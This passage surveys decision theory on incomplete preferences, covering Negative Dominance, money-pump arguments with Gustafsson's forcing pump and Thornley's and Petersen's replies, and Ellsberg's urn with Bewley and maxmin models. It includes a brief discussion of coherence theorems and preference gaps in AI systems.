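Bader's argument doesn't determine what Mira should do, because neither option stochastically dominates the other. Keeping what she has guarantees her something at least as good as (0, 0), and the toss gives her no chance of that. But the toss gives her a 50% chance of something at least as good as (2, −1), which she has no chance of getting if she keeps what she has. It also makes no difference which prize goes with heads, whereas in Hare's puzzle the gaps within each state depend on how the coin pairs the boxes' contents.

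Lederman argues that Mira need not prefer the toss, based on Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent who prefers one lottery to another prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. For complete preferences this is almost trivial, since it amounts to the principle that one lottery is at least as good as another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best.

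With incomplete preferences, the case for Negative Dominance is that a preference for a gamble needs an explanation. Mira has no taste for gambling as such, so the explanation should lie in the prizes, but she doesn't prefer either prize to what she has. Suppose she may choose any of (0, 0), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) when offered all three. It would be odd if she could no longer choose (0, 0) once a coin toss between the other two replaced them.

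Lederman's first diagnosis is that averages leave out how the goods are combined. A toss between (2, 2) and (−1, −1) has the same averages as Mira's toss, but it gives her a chance at a prize she prefers to what she has. Someone could therefore reject averages for gambles that mix both goods but keep them for gambles on marbles alone or matchsticks alone.

### How the conflict with independence arises

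Even this more modest use of averages leads to the conflict if Mira's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proved that no preorder over lotteries can satisfy all of the following:

- **Pareto.** More of one good, with no less of the other, is better.
- **Gaps.** The agent has a gap between (0, 0) and each of (2, −1) and (−1, 2).
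- **Unidimensional expectations.** If a lottery's outcomes differ in only one good, the agent is indifferent between the lottery and its average outcome.
- **Independence.** The standard axiom on mixing lotteries.
- **Negative Dominance.**

With Mira's numbers, the proof runs as follows.

1. An even chance of (2, 0) or (−2, 0) averages to (0, 0), so Mira is indifferent between that gamble and what she has. The same is true of an even chance of (0, 2) or (0, −2).
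2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a gamble that gives her each of these four outcomes with a probability of one quarter.
3. Now improve two of the outcomes, by changing (−2, 0) to (−2, 2) and (0, −2) to (2, −2). Mira prefers the improved gamble to what she has.
4. Two of the improved gamble's outcomes, (−2, 2) and (0, 2), include a gain of two marbles. An even chance of these two is exactly as good as (−1, 2). Likewise, an even chance of (2, 0) or (2, −2) is exactly as good as (2, −1).
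5. By independence, the improved gamble is exactly as good as an even chance of (−1, 2) or (2, −1), which is Mira's coin toss. She must therefore prefer the toss to what she has, although she prefers neither of its prizes, and this violates Negative Dominance.

In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that every trade-off between the goods leaves a gap, so Mira wouldn't give up a marble even for a million matchsticks. But the proof uses only the two gaps listed above, so the same conflict arises for someone who would give up one of either good for six of the other but has gaps at two for one.

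Diminishing value and aversion to risk don't remove the conflict either. It remains when Lederman replaces unidimensional expectations with two weaker conditions on outcomes that differ in only one good. The first is that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good as the one in between. The second is that every gamble on such outcomes must be exactly as good as some certain amount of that good, which lies strictly between the gamble's best and worst results if they differ.

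Instead of independence, a related result assumes that every lottery is exactly as good as some certain outcome, and that the amount of each good in that outcome depends only on the lottery's chances for that good. Lederman considers these assumptions poorly motivated. Like averages, they take no account of how the goods are combined.

A large enough set of utility functions does avoid the conflict. Lederman proved that if the set contains every function that never falls as marbles or matchsticks increase, the resulting preferences satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance. But these preferences violate unidimensional expectations, and the agent has very few preferences between gambles. For example, suppose a gamble offers a 99% chance of gaining a thousand marbles and a 1% chance of losing one. The agent would not prefer it to what they have now, (0, 0), because one function in the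 set gives a value of 1 to everything at least as good as (0, 0) and 0 to everything else, and so ranks the gamble lower.

### Two people and two lives

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps themselves. In 2025 they retitled the paper *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. Their subject is which outcomes are better, rather than what one person prefers, and their example has two people and two incomparable lives, an artist's and a banker's. A slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. One coin toss determines the result of either lottery:

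| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lives | first person artist, second person banker | first person banker, second person artist |
| Shared lives | both improved artist | both banker |

Each person has an even chance of the two lives under either lottery, but the artist's life is better under the shared-lives lottery, so that lottery gives each person a stochastically dominant prospect. Shared lives is therefore better overall, by a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. The principle applies only when each person is equally likely to exist under both options, so it leaves open whether existing is better than not existing.

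Negative Dominance gives the opposite result. An outcome with one artist and one banker seems incomparable with an outcome with two bankers, because only one person's life differs and the two lives are incomparable. The same seems true of an outcome with two artists, even if their lives are slightly improved. If so, no outcome of shared lives is better than any outcome of separate lives, and therefore shared lives is not the better lottery. Anyone who accepts both principles must deny that the two lives are incomparable.

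This argument does not use independence, so rejecting that axiom because of Mira's case does not answer it. One could instead reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians do. The argument also has less force against gaps in one person's tastes. A lottery is plausibly better overall if it gives every person a better prospect, but marbles and matchsticks have no interests of their own. Lederman makes the same point about abstract dimensions of value.

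### What to give up

Lederman developed a theory that drops independence but keeps gaps and Negative Dominance. If all of a lottery's outcomes are comparable with one another, the agent treats the lottery as equal to its average. The agent also prefers stochastically dominant lotteries. Under this theory, Mira would accept a toss between (2, 2) and (−1, −1) but need not accept her own toss. In Hare's puzzle, she would take the dollar.

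In this theory, however, mixing can change a ranking in ways that are hard to justify. For example, the four-outcome gamble in step 2 is not exactly as good as what Mira has, although each half of it is. People who violate independence in Allais's lotteries may be giving extra weight to a guaranteed result, but Lederman doesn't see how that explanation could apply here. The multi-utility representation also no longer holds, and Lederman could not find a simple utility formula to replace it.

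Both puzzles disappear if preferences have no gaps. If Mira had a fixed exchange rate between marbles and matchsticks, she would prefer at least one of the prizes in the toss to what she has. At a rate of one for one, she would prefer both. But she would then need an exact rate for every pair of goods, and the person who can't rank law against the clarinet would be irrational. Bales and colleagues add that a finite mind may be unable to maintain consistent preferences over infinitely many outcomes, and that rationality shouldn't demand the impossible. They don't expect this to persuade defenders of the standard theory.

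An agent who gives up Negative Dominance can keep independence and the set of utility functions. Mira must then prefer a gamble for some feature of the whole gamble, since she doesn't prefer any of its prizes. E-admissibility makes this less odd. In a choice between (0, 0), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), it rules out (0, 0), just as it ruled out the orchestra job, and replacing the two trades with a coin toss between them doesn't change that. Lederman finds this implausible because Mira may keep (0, 0) when either trade is the only alternative.

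Negative Dominance is easier to reject if gaps come from vagueness, as Broome held. The toss can then be better under every way of making "better" precise, even though neither prize is better under all of them. Tarsney and colleagues think rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response for people who believe in incomparability. Doing so would also commit those people to rejecting deferentialism, which several prominent defenders of incomplete preferences accept.

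## A series of trades that can end in a loss

An agent with an apple can swap it for an orange. If they do, they can then pay a penny to swap the orange back for the apple. The agent has a preferential gap between the two fruits, and a difference of one penny is too small to make them prefer either option.

| Choices | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | Apple |
| Accept the first swap, refuse the second | Orange |
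| Accept both swaps | Apple, minus a penny |

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences. But an agent who accepts both has paid a penny for an apple they already had.

Philosophers call a series of offers like this a money pump, and use them to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The classic example in *Money-Pump Arguments* is an academic with circular preferences. The academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

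The academic wanted each of those changes, whereas the agent with the fruit only had no objection to either swap. Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to accept every step. The fruit swaps are not forcing, so the trader cannot rely on them to make money. The agent may rationally stop at the orange, in which case the trader has exchanged an orange for an apple and earned nothing.

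### How the agent treats later choices

Whether the agent can lose the penny depends on how they account for later choices. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last. They may take the orange, since they don't prefer the apple, and may then pay a penny to swap back, since they don't prefer the orange to an apple minus a penny.

A naive agent compares all the possible results at the start and picks an acceptable plan without considering whether they will stick to it. They would not plan to accept both swaps, because keeping the apple is better. They might plan to stop at the orange, but if they reassess only their remaining options once they have it, they may pay the penny after all.

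A sophisticated agent uses backward induction: they predict their last choice and work back from it. This protects the academic from the dean's original scheme, but not from a rearranged one. Suppose the dean first offers to let the academic keep the full professorship for $20, with no further offers if they accept. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if they refuse that too, they choose between the assistant post and the full professorship. The academic predicts that they would choose the assistant post at the end, so they would accept the associate post before that. They would rather pay $20 for the full professorship than take the associate post, so they accept the first offer and pay for a contract they could have kept for nothing.

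In the fruit example, backward induction fails at the first step because the agent has no preference at the last choice and so cannot predict what they would do. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed splitting the problem into one version for each possible last choice. If the agent assumes that they would keep the orange, either fruit is acceptable. If they assume that they would pay a penny to swap back, they should keep the apple, so they don't lose the penny in either version.

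A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and follows it, even if reassessing their options later would permit them to depart from it. They either keep the apple or trade it for the orange and stop there. Resolute choice can require an agent with circular preferences to choose something they like less at some point, but it never does so here, because the agent doesn't prefer the apple minus a penny to the orange.

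### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson's argument for completeness begins by trying to show that a rational agent must refuse the first swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments* the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Accepting both swaps is irrational, because the agent pays for something they could have kept for free.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
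3. The second swap is not irrational. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, and the agent has no preference between those. The original apple is a sunk cost.
4. The first swap is therefore irrational if the agent goes on to accept the second.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if the agent would stop at the orange.

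Step 3 relies on a principle called decision-tree separability. The conclusion generalises to a rule of precaution. Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and a soured X. Under the rule, the agent should take X now if they do not prefer Y to the soured X.

An agent who follows this rule avoids the original pump. But the rule requires them to pay in a longer one, where they again start with an apple and know all the offers in advance.

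| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple, minus a penny | Go to offer 2 |
| 2 | Apple, minus two pence | Go to offer 3 |
| 3 | Orange | Go to offer 4 |
| 4 | Orange, minus a penny | Keep the apple |

The agent might accept or refuse offer 4. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave them with the orange minus a penny, and could not lead to anything they prefer to the orange, so under the rule they take the orange. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between an apple minus two pence and an orange, and they might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could thus leave them with an apple minus two pence, and could not lead to anything they prefer to an apple minus a penny. So they accept offer 1 and pay a penny, although they could have kept the apple for free by refusing all four offers.

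The argument also assumes that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made slightly worse. If the gaps are wide enough, Gustafsson can extend the series backwards until the agent pays a large sum to avoid it.

One objection is that complete preferences demand too much of a finite mind. Gustafsson replies that completeness requires only a method for ranking options when they come up, not a stored ranking of every pair, just as a calculator can work out any sum it is given without storing every sum.

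### What the precaution rule adds

The cautious agent pays in the four-offer pump because of the precaution rule. A myopic agent would compare their apple with an apple minus a penny and refuse the offer that costs the cautious agent a penny. They would do the same at offer 2. They could still lose later, by refusing a free orange and then paying a penny for one, but they would not have to.

The rule also goes beyond what a set of utility functions supports. Suppose the apple scores 10 and 0 on two functions, the orange scores 0 and 10, and each penny lost lowers both scores by 1. Let *q* be the agent's probability that they would pay for the orange at offer 4. On the first function, taking the orange at offer 3 scores 0, and refusing it has an expected score of 10(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 10 − 11*q*. Refusing is better on that function unless *q* is at least 10/11. An agent who is less than about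 91% sure that they would pay at offer 4 therefore has a gap at offer 3 rather than a preference for the orange.

Gustafsson's derivation of the rule doesn't refer to the agent's probabilities, so it applies even when *q* is zero. The precaution seems pointless for an agent who is certain that they would always break such ties in a way that avoids losses. Gustafsson replies to this objection that a tie-breaking rule can't make the other choice irrational unless separability is false. The argument for completeness therefore depends heavily on the claim that options the agent has already passed up are irrelevant.

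*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, makes a similar complaint about Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences. The complaint has less force there, because an academic who remembers every earlier offer still prefers the assistant post at the last choice the dean offers, and would have to act against that preference to keep the full professorship. The agent with the orange, by contrast, can use their memory of the apple without acting against any preference.

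### Remembering what was turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy that uses this memory. The agent never chooses anything they consider worse than an option they have already turned down. After swapping the apple for the orange, they cannot take an apple minus a penny, so they keep the orange. The policy also allows them to refuse the first swap.

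Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against their preferences, provided that strict preference is transitive and the agent can foresee the offers and their own choices. Suppose the policy excluded the orange because it was worse than an apple the agent had turned down, and left only a pear that they liked less than the orange. By transitivity, the pear would also be worse than the apple, so an agent who looked ahead would have kept the apple and never reached that choice.

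In the four-offer pump, the policy prevents the agent from paying for the orange at offer 4 after refusing it for free at offer 3. But it does not prevent them from accepting offer 1, because they have not turned anything down yet. Thornley later proposed a broader rule, Caprice, which excludes any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. Keeping the apple throughout is better than accepting offer 1, so Caprice excludes accepting it. The agent may end up with either fruit, at no cost.

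Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves more general results for a similar rule, dynamic strong maximality. At each choice, the agent considers which remaining plans are acceptable and excludes any that is worse than a plan available earlier. In the original pump, stopping at the orange and paying to swap back both seem acceptable after the first swap. The rule excludes paying to swap back because keeping the apple from the start would have been better.

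Instead of transitivity, Petersen assumes only Suzumura's weaker condition on circles of preference. When there is no uncertainty, this is enough to stop anyone from forcing a loss on even a myopic agent. Dynamic strong maximality also protects the agent from losses that their preferences merely permit:

- **Naive choice.** The agent never ends up with a plan that was worse than another available plan. With uncertainty, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
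- **Sophisticated choice.** Backward induction with Rabinowicz's splitting gives the same protection, and no longer needs that restriction on probabilities. Splitting alone is not enough in every tree.
- **Resolute choice.** The protection is automatic, because the agent never adopts a plan that is worse than another and never abandons the plan they adopted.

These theorems show that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid losses. They don't refute Gustafsson's argument, because dynamic strong maximality violates separability. Someone could accept that the agent will never lose a penny and still hold that no requirement of rationality forbids the second swap.

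This distinction matters less to Thornley, whose subject is how advanced AI systems will behave. Many writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or else follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's establish which preferences a utility function can represent, and neither deals with losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

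Gustafsson's book comes closer, but its arguments have premises one can reject, such as separability. Its money pumps for transitivity and independence also assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences can resist those too.

### Two people and a pizza

An agent who avoids losses might still do better by getting rid of the gaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to do so. Their argument treats an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents, each with its own complete preferences. In their example the committee consists of two people choosing a pizza, who accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

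| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose, for illustration, that half the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they refuse every swap, David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they have anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so David averages 2.5 and John 2. Both do better because they have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

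If they started with anchovy three times as often as mushroom, giving up both vetoes would leave them with less anchovy than before, and David might object. They could keep the amount of anchovy the same by holding a lottery in advance that gives David only a one in three chance of having to give up his veto.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent who, like the person choosing between law and the clarinet, prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Such an agent can fill the gaps, possibly at random, so that the only overall effect is to replace worse results with better ones. Once no such pattern remains, a utility function can represent the agent's ranking of the outcomes, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising utility. They acknowledge that the argument is incomplete, for example because it assumes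 that the subagents agree about which offers are likely.

Thornley replied in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps. Under Caprice, the pair would compare whole plans:

| Plan | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only the swap to anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only the swap to pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

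Caprice excludes refusing both swaps, because accepting both gives each person a higher average. The pair therefore gets the benefit of the contract without signing one. Caprice permits the other three plans.

This reply works only if the pair plans early enough. Once they know that they have a mushroom pizza and anchovy is the only swap on offer, Caprice permits them to refuse it, since David would gain and John would lose. Thornley argues that this doesn't pressure an agent to change its preferences, because an agent that foresees the offers can plan for them, and one that doesn't won't know what it missed. But a far-sighted designer of short-sighted agents would know, and Thornley accepts that such a designer could have reason to fill the gaps in their preferences. Evolution and AI training may resemble that situation.

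### One path or every choice

All three plans that Caprice permits match a complete ranking. Someone who accepts both swaps acts as if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Someone who accepts only the swap to anchovy acts as if they ranked anchovy top. Wentworth made this objection to Petersen's results, arguing that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. For anyone who hopes to use preference gaps to make AI systems accept being shut down, the system's behaviour matters, not the other plans it might have chosen.

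Petersen replies that a choice doesn't reveal a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water might still set off towards the hay. We could then predict that it would reach the hay, but not that it would choose hay next time.

The fruit swaps can test this if we give the agent the same offers on many separate occasions. Under Thornley's policy, the agent would sometimes end with the apple and sometimes with the orange, but never with a lost penny. A utility maximiser who was indifferent between the fruits could do the same, so we cannot tell the two apart from this tree alone. We can tell them apart with the sweetening test, in which we add a penny to the apple on other occasions, because only the agent with a gap will still sometimes take the orange. That agent's choices look like a utility maximiser's on each path taken, but not across separate decisions.

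That result assumes that the agent starts afresh on each occasion. If they remember every option they have turned down, their whole life becomes a single decision tree. Suppose someone chooses an orange over an apple and a penny, and then has an unexpected chance to swap the orange for a plain apple. They have a gap between the orange and the plain apple, but the policy now forbids the swap. Thornley accepts that a wide enough range of past choices would make such an agent's preferences complete in practice, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

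Petersen proves that unexpected offers can remove only some of the agent's freedom to choose. If later choices bring no new options, the agent remains as free as before to choose among the acceptable ones. For the case where they do bring new options, Petersen sorts all the options into groups, so that the agent can compare any two in the same group but no two from different groups. The agent can then still choose among at least as many options as there are groups.

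But options cannot always be sorted this way. The career chooser can compare a law job that pays a fortune with both the original law job and the clarinet, but cannot compare the original law job with the clarinet. Petersen's guarantee therefore covers a person who would not give up music for any salary, but not one who would give it up for a large enough pay rise.

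## Ellsberg's urn: beliefs that no single probability fits

In the career choice, the coin tosses and the fruit swaps, the gaps came from the agent's tastes. An agent who cares only about money can have gaps too, if the evidence doesn't settle how likely each result is. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and each of four tickets pays $100 on certain colours.

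| Ticket | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer the red ticket to the black one and the black-or-yellow ticket to the red-or-yellow one. In both cases, they choose the ticket whose chance of winning they know. Decision theorists call a bet risky if the agent knows its chances and ambiguous if the agent knows them only partly or not at all.

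Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of the three colours. Every ticket pays either $100 or nothing, so we can give those results utilities of 100 and 0 whatever the person's attitude to risk. Preferring red to black then requires *r* > *b*. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*. No probability function satisfies both conditions. The argument doesn't depend on the number of red balls, so it also applies to someone who doubts that there are 30.

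These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The red and black tickets both pay nothing on yellow, and the other two both pay $100 on yellow. Yellow should therefore make no difference to either choice, so both come down to red against black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pattern is a robust finding for many experimental subjects but not universal, and some experiments suggest it is rarer than people usually suppose.

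### A range for black

The description of the urn fixes *r* at 1/3 and allows *b* to be anything from 0 to 2/3, with *y* equal to 2/3 − *b*. We can represent these beliefs by a credal set with one probability function for each value of *b*. This includes values of *b* that don't correspond to a whole number of balls, because an agent might, for example, consider two compositions equally likely.

| Ticket | Expected utility | No black balls (*b* = 0) | Equal numbers (*b* = 1/3) | No yellow balls (*b* = 2/3) |
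|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100/3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 100*b* | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 100(1 − *b*) | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 200/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The probabilities of black and yellow can each be anything from 0 to 2/3, but they always add up to 2/3, so the probability of drawing one or the other is exact. Listing a separate range for each colour would lose this constraint.

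The set is also not a list of candidates for one true belief that the agent has trouble identifying. The philosopher Katie Steele pointed out that if the agent were acting on such a belief, some function in the set would fit both common choices, but none does.

### What the rules recommend

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, which ranks each ticket by its lowest expected utility. That is 33.3 for red, 0 for black, 33.3 for red-or-yellow and 66.7 for black-or-yellow, so maxmin produces both common choices. It uses a different probability function for each ambiguous ticket. The worst case for black is an urn with no black balls, and the worst case for red-or-yellow is an urn with no yellow ones. A narrower range of probabilities for black would give the same result, as long as it extended both below and above 1/3.

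In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) instead used a unanimity rule, under which the agent prefers one option to another only if it is better on every probability function in the set. Red is better than black when *b* is below 1/3 and worse when *b* is above 1/3, so the agent has a gap between them, and another between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent leaves the status quo only for something they prefer to it. An agent who already holds either the red or the black ticket will therefore refuse to exchange it for the other.

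Inertia also affects prices. Suppose the agent values money linearly and starts with no ticket. They will buy a red ticket for less than $33.33 and sell one for more, where selling means promising to pay $100 if red comes up. They won't buy a black ticket at any positive price, in case there are no black balls, and won't sell one for less than $66.67, in case there are no yellow balls.

Maximality and E-admissibility disagreed about the orchestra job, but here both permit either ticket in either choice. If all four tickets are available at once, both rules exclude the red ticket, because black-or-yellow is better on every function. Both still permit the black ticket, even though black-or-yellow pays whenever black does and also pays on yellow. The two tickets tie if there are no yellow balls, and that one tie is enough to keep the black ticket permissible. The stricter version of maximality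 excludes the black ticket, because under that version such a tie isn't enough to keep an option permissible.

Only maxmin predicts the common choices. Maximality and E-admissibility permit them but also permit the opposite ones, and under Bewley's rule the choice depends on which ticket the agent starts with. A credal set therefore explains Ellsberg's pattern only if we also assume that the agent dislikes ambiguity.

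### Giving up independence or completeness

Maxmin keeps completeness, since any two tickets can be compared by their lowest values, but it violates independence. The black and yellow tickets both have a lowest value of 0, so a maxmin agent is indifferent between them. Independence requires the agent to remain indifferent when a fair coin toss mixes each with the black ticket. Mixing black with black leaves the black ticket, whose lowest value is still 0. Mixing yellow with black gives a chance of winning of ½(2/3 − *b*) + ½*b*, which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so the agent prefers this mixture.

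The mixture is better because the two tickets hedge each other. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory therefore requires independence only when the agent mixes both options with a constant act, which cannot hedge anything because its result does not depend on the state. It also adds an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which an even mixture of two acts is at least as good as either if the agent is indifferent between them.

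Bewley's rule satisfies independence in full. Mixing two tickets with a third shrinks the difference in their expected utilities by the same proportion on every probability function, so it can't change which ticket has the higher expected utility on any of them. The rule violates completeness instead, except between constant acts.

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes both Bewley's rule and its reverse, which counts one option as at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under at least one function in the set. The reversed rule makes preferences complete but not transitive. The $100 red and black tickets each count as at least as good as the other, and so do the $100 black ticket and a $101 red ticket, yet the agent prefers the $101 red ticket to the $100 one. The pay rise could produce the same kind of ranking,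 in which indifference is not transitive.

### Preferences one can defend

Gilboa and Schmeidler later combined maxmin with Bewley's rule in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009), which gives one agent two preference relations. A preference is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. The objective relation may be incomplete because the evidence may not support a ranking, but the subjective relation must be complete because the agent will eventually have to choose. Gilboa and colleagues compare this difference to the one between criminal and civil courts. A criminal court convicts only if it can convince others that the defendant is guilty, while a civil court has to decide between two parties even when the evidence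 is weak.

The objective relation satisfies Bewley's axioms and the subjective one satisfies most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Two further axioms connect them:

- **Consistency.** If *f* is objectively at least as good as *g*, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- **Caution.** If *g* is not objectively at least as good as a constant act *f*, then *f* is subjectively at least as good as *g*.

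Gilboa and colleagues prove that these conditions hold if and only if one utility function *u* and one closed, convex set *C* of probability functions represent both relations:

*f* is objectively at least as good as *g* exactly when E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] ≥ E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] for every *p* in *C*;

*f* is subjectively at least as good as *g* exactly when min E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] ≥ min E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)], where each minimum is over *C*.

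Uncertainty aversion follows from the other axioms, so it does not need to be assumed separately. In the urn example, the agent has no objective ranking of red against black, so by Caution it chooses red.

An observer who sees only the agent's final choices can still identify its objective preferences, which are the ones that no mixing reverses. Ellsberg's second pair of tickets tests the preference between the first pair. An even mixture of red and yellow gives half the chance of winning that red-or-yellow does, and the same holds for black and yellow compared with black-or-yellow. The maxmin agent prefers red to black but prefers the black-and-yellow mixture to the red-and-yellow one, so its preference for red is not objective.

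Gilboa and colleagues admit that Caution is extreme. Suppose a ticket pays $100 on black and costs one cent on any other colour. Its expected value is positive unless *b* is below about 0.0001, and could be almost $67. A maxmin agent with the full credal set would still rather have no ticket, because the urn might contain no black balls.

Consistency is much harder to give up, since without it the agent could choose against their own best arguments. If we drop Caution but keep the other axioms and uncertainty aversion, the agent can apply maxmin to a smaller set of functions than the one that defines the objective relation. They might consider every value of *b* possible but guard only against values from 0.2 to 0.45. They could also choose a single function from the set and maximise expected utility with it. Gilboa and colleagues show that this is effectively the only way to satisfy both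 Consistency and the usual expected-utility axioms.

### Uncertain beliefs and uncertain tastes

The objective relation ranks every pair of constant acts, so it does not describe someone who can't choose between law and the clarinet. Bewley's model has one utility function and a set of probability functions. The reverse model has one probability function and a set of utility functions, so all of the incompleteness comes from tastes. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) gives axioms for this reverse model and shows that, given independence and continuity, a preference fits at least one of the two models exactly when it satisfies a partial form of completeness.

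Someone may be unsure about both their probabilities and their utilities. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, describes two ways to represent this. One keeps separate sets of probability and utility functions, and requires a preferred option to have higher expected utility under every combination of the two. The other uses a set of particular probability-utility pairs, as if each member of a committee had their own beliefs and tastes.

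Pairs are harder to work with, because the average of two pairs need not be a pair. Suppose one committee member gives black a probability of 0.2 and a holiday a utility of 0.2, where the best prize has utility 1 and the worst 0. Another member gives both 0.6. A bet that pays the best prize if the ball is black is worth 0.2 to the first member and 0.6 to the second, for an average of 0.4. A bet that pays the holiday if the ball is black is worth 0.04 and 0.36, for an average of 0.2. On average, the holiday is worth half as much as the best prize if the ball is black. For the other colours, the same calculation gives a third. So the averaged function values a holiday differently depending on the colour of the ball, although neither member does. Nau proved that removing completeness from the standard axioms leaves a set of such state-dependent functions, only one of which has to be an ordinary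 pair. A representation by pairs alone needs a stronger axiom to keep tastes independent of the state.

Nau thought no compelling axioms supported the approach with separate sets. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) later gave two sets of axioms for representing incomplete beliefs and tastes together, and *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (Riella, 2015) did the same starting from a preorder instead of strict preference. In the version stated in *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020), the agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when *f* has the higher expected utility for every pairing of a probability function from one set with a utility function from another. Bewley's model is the special case with one utility function, and the model with complete beliefs is the special case with one probability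 function.

Karni and Vierø also explain how to measure the two kinds of incompleteness separately. To measure beliefs about black, we compare the black ticket with lotteries that pay the same $100 with a known probability. The agent can't rank the ticket against any lottery whose chance of winning is from 0 to 2/3. Karni and Vierø prove that, for preferences of this kind, the width of this range does not depend on the prizes or on the agent's utility functions. To measure tastes, we compare a lottery of known probability with guaranteed sums of money. Suppose the agent is torn between valuing money linearly and valuing it by its square root. A one-in-three chance of $100 is worth $33.33 by the first standard and $11.11 by the second, so the agent can't rank it against sums in between. If we compare the black ticket directly with guaranteed sums, both kinds of incompleteness affect the result.

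### Participants who let a coin decide

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used the comparison with lotteries to look for incomplete beliefs in the laboratory. They recruited 55 people in Maastricht and gave each of them 21 choices between two urns. Urn A held 100 balls in a stated mixture, which ran from all red to all black in steps of five over the 21 choices. Urn B also held 100 red and black balls, but only a colleague with no other part in the experiment knew the proportions. Participants first picked a winning colour, which paid €15 from either urn. Because the prize was the same, tastes for money could not produce a gap, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti traced most of their subjects' gaps to tastes. In each choice, participants could take either urn or a third option, labelled as indifference, that left the choice of urn to a fair random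 device. At the end, one of the choices determined their payment.

Someone who thinks Urn B has a 42% chance of winning should take Urn A when it offers more than 42% and Urn B when Urn A offers less. They can be indifferent in at most one of the 21 choices. The same is true of a maxmin agent, who also gives Urn B a single value. But someone whose beliefs range from 33% to 47% has a preferential gap between the urns when Urn A offers 35%, 40% or 45%, and might use the random device in all three cases.

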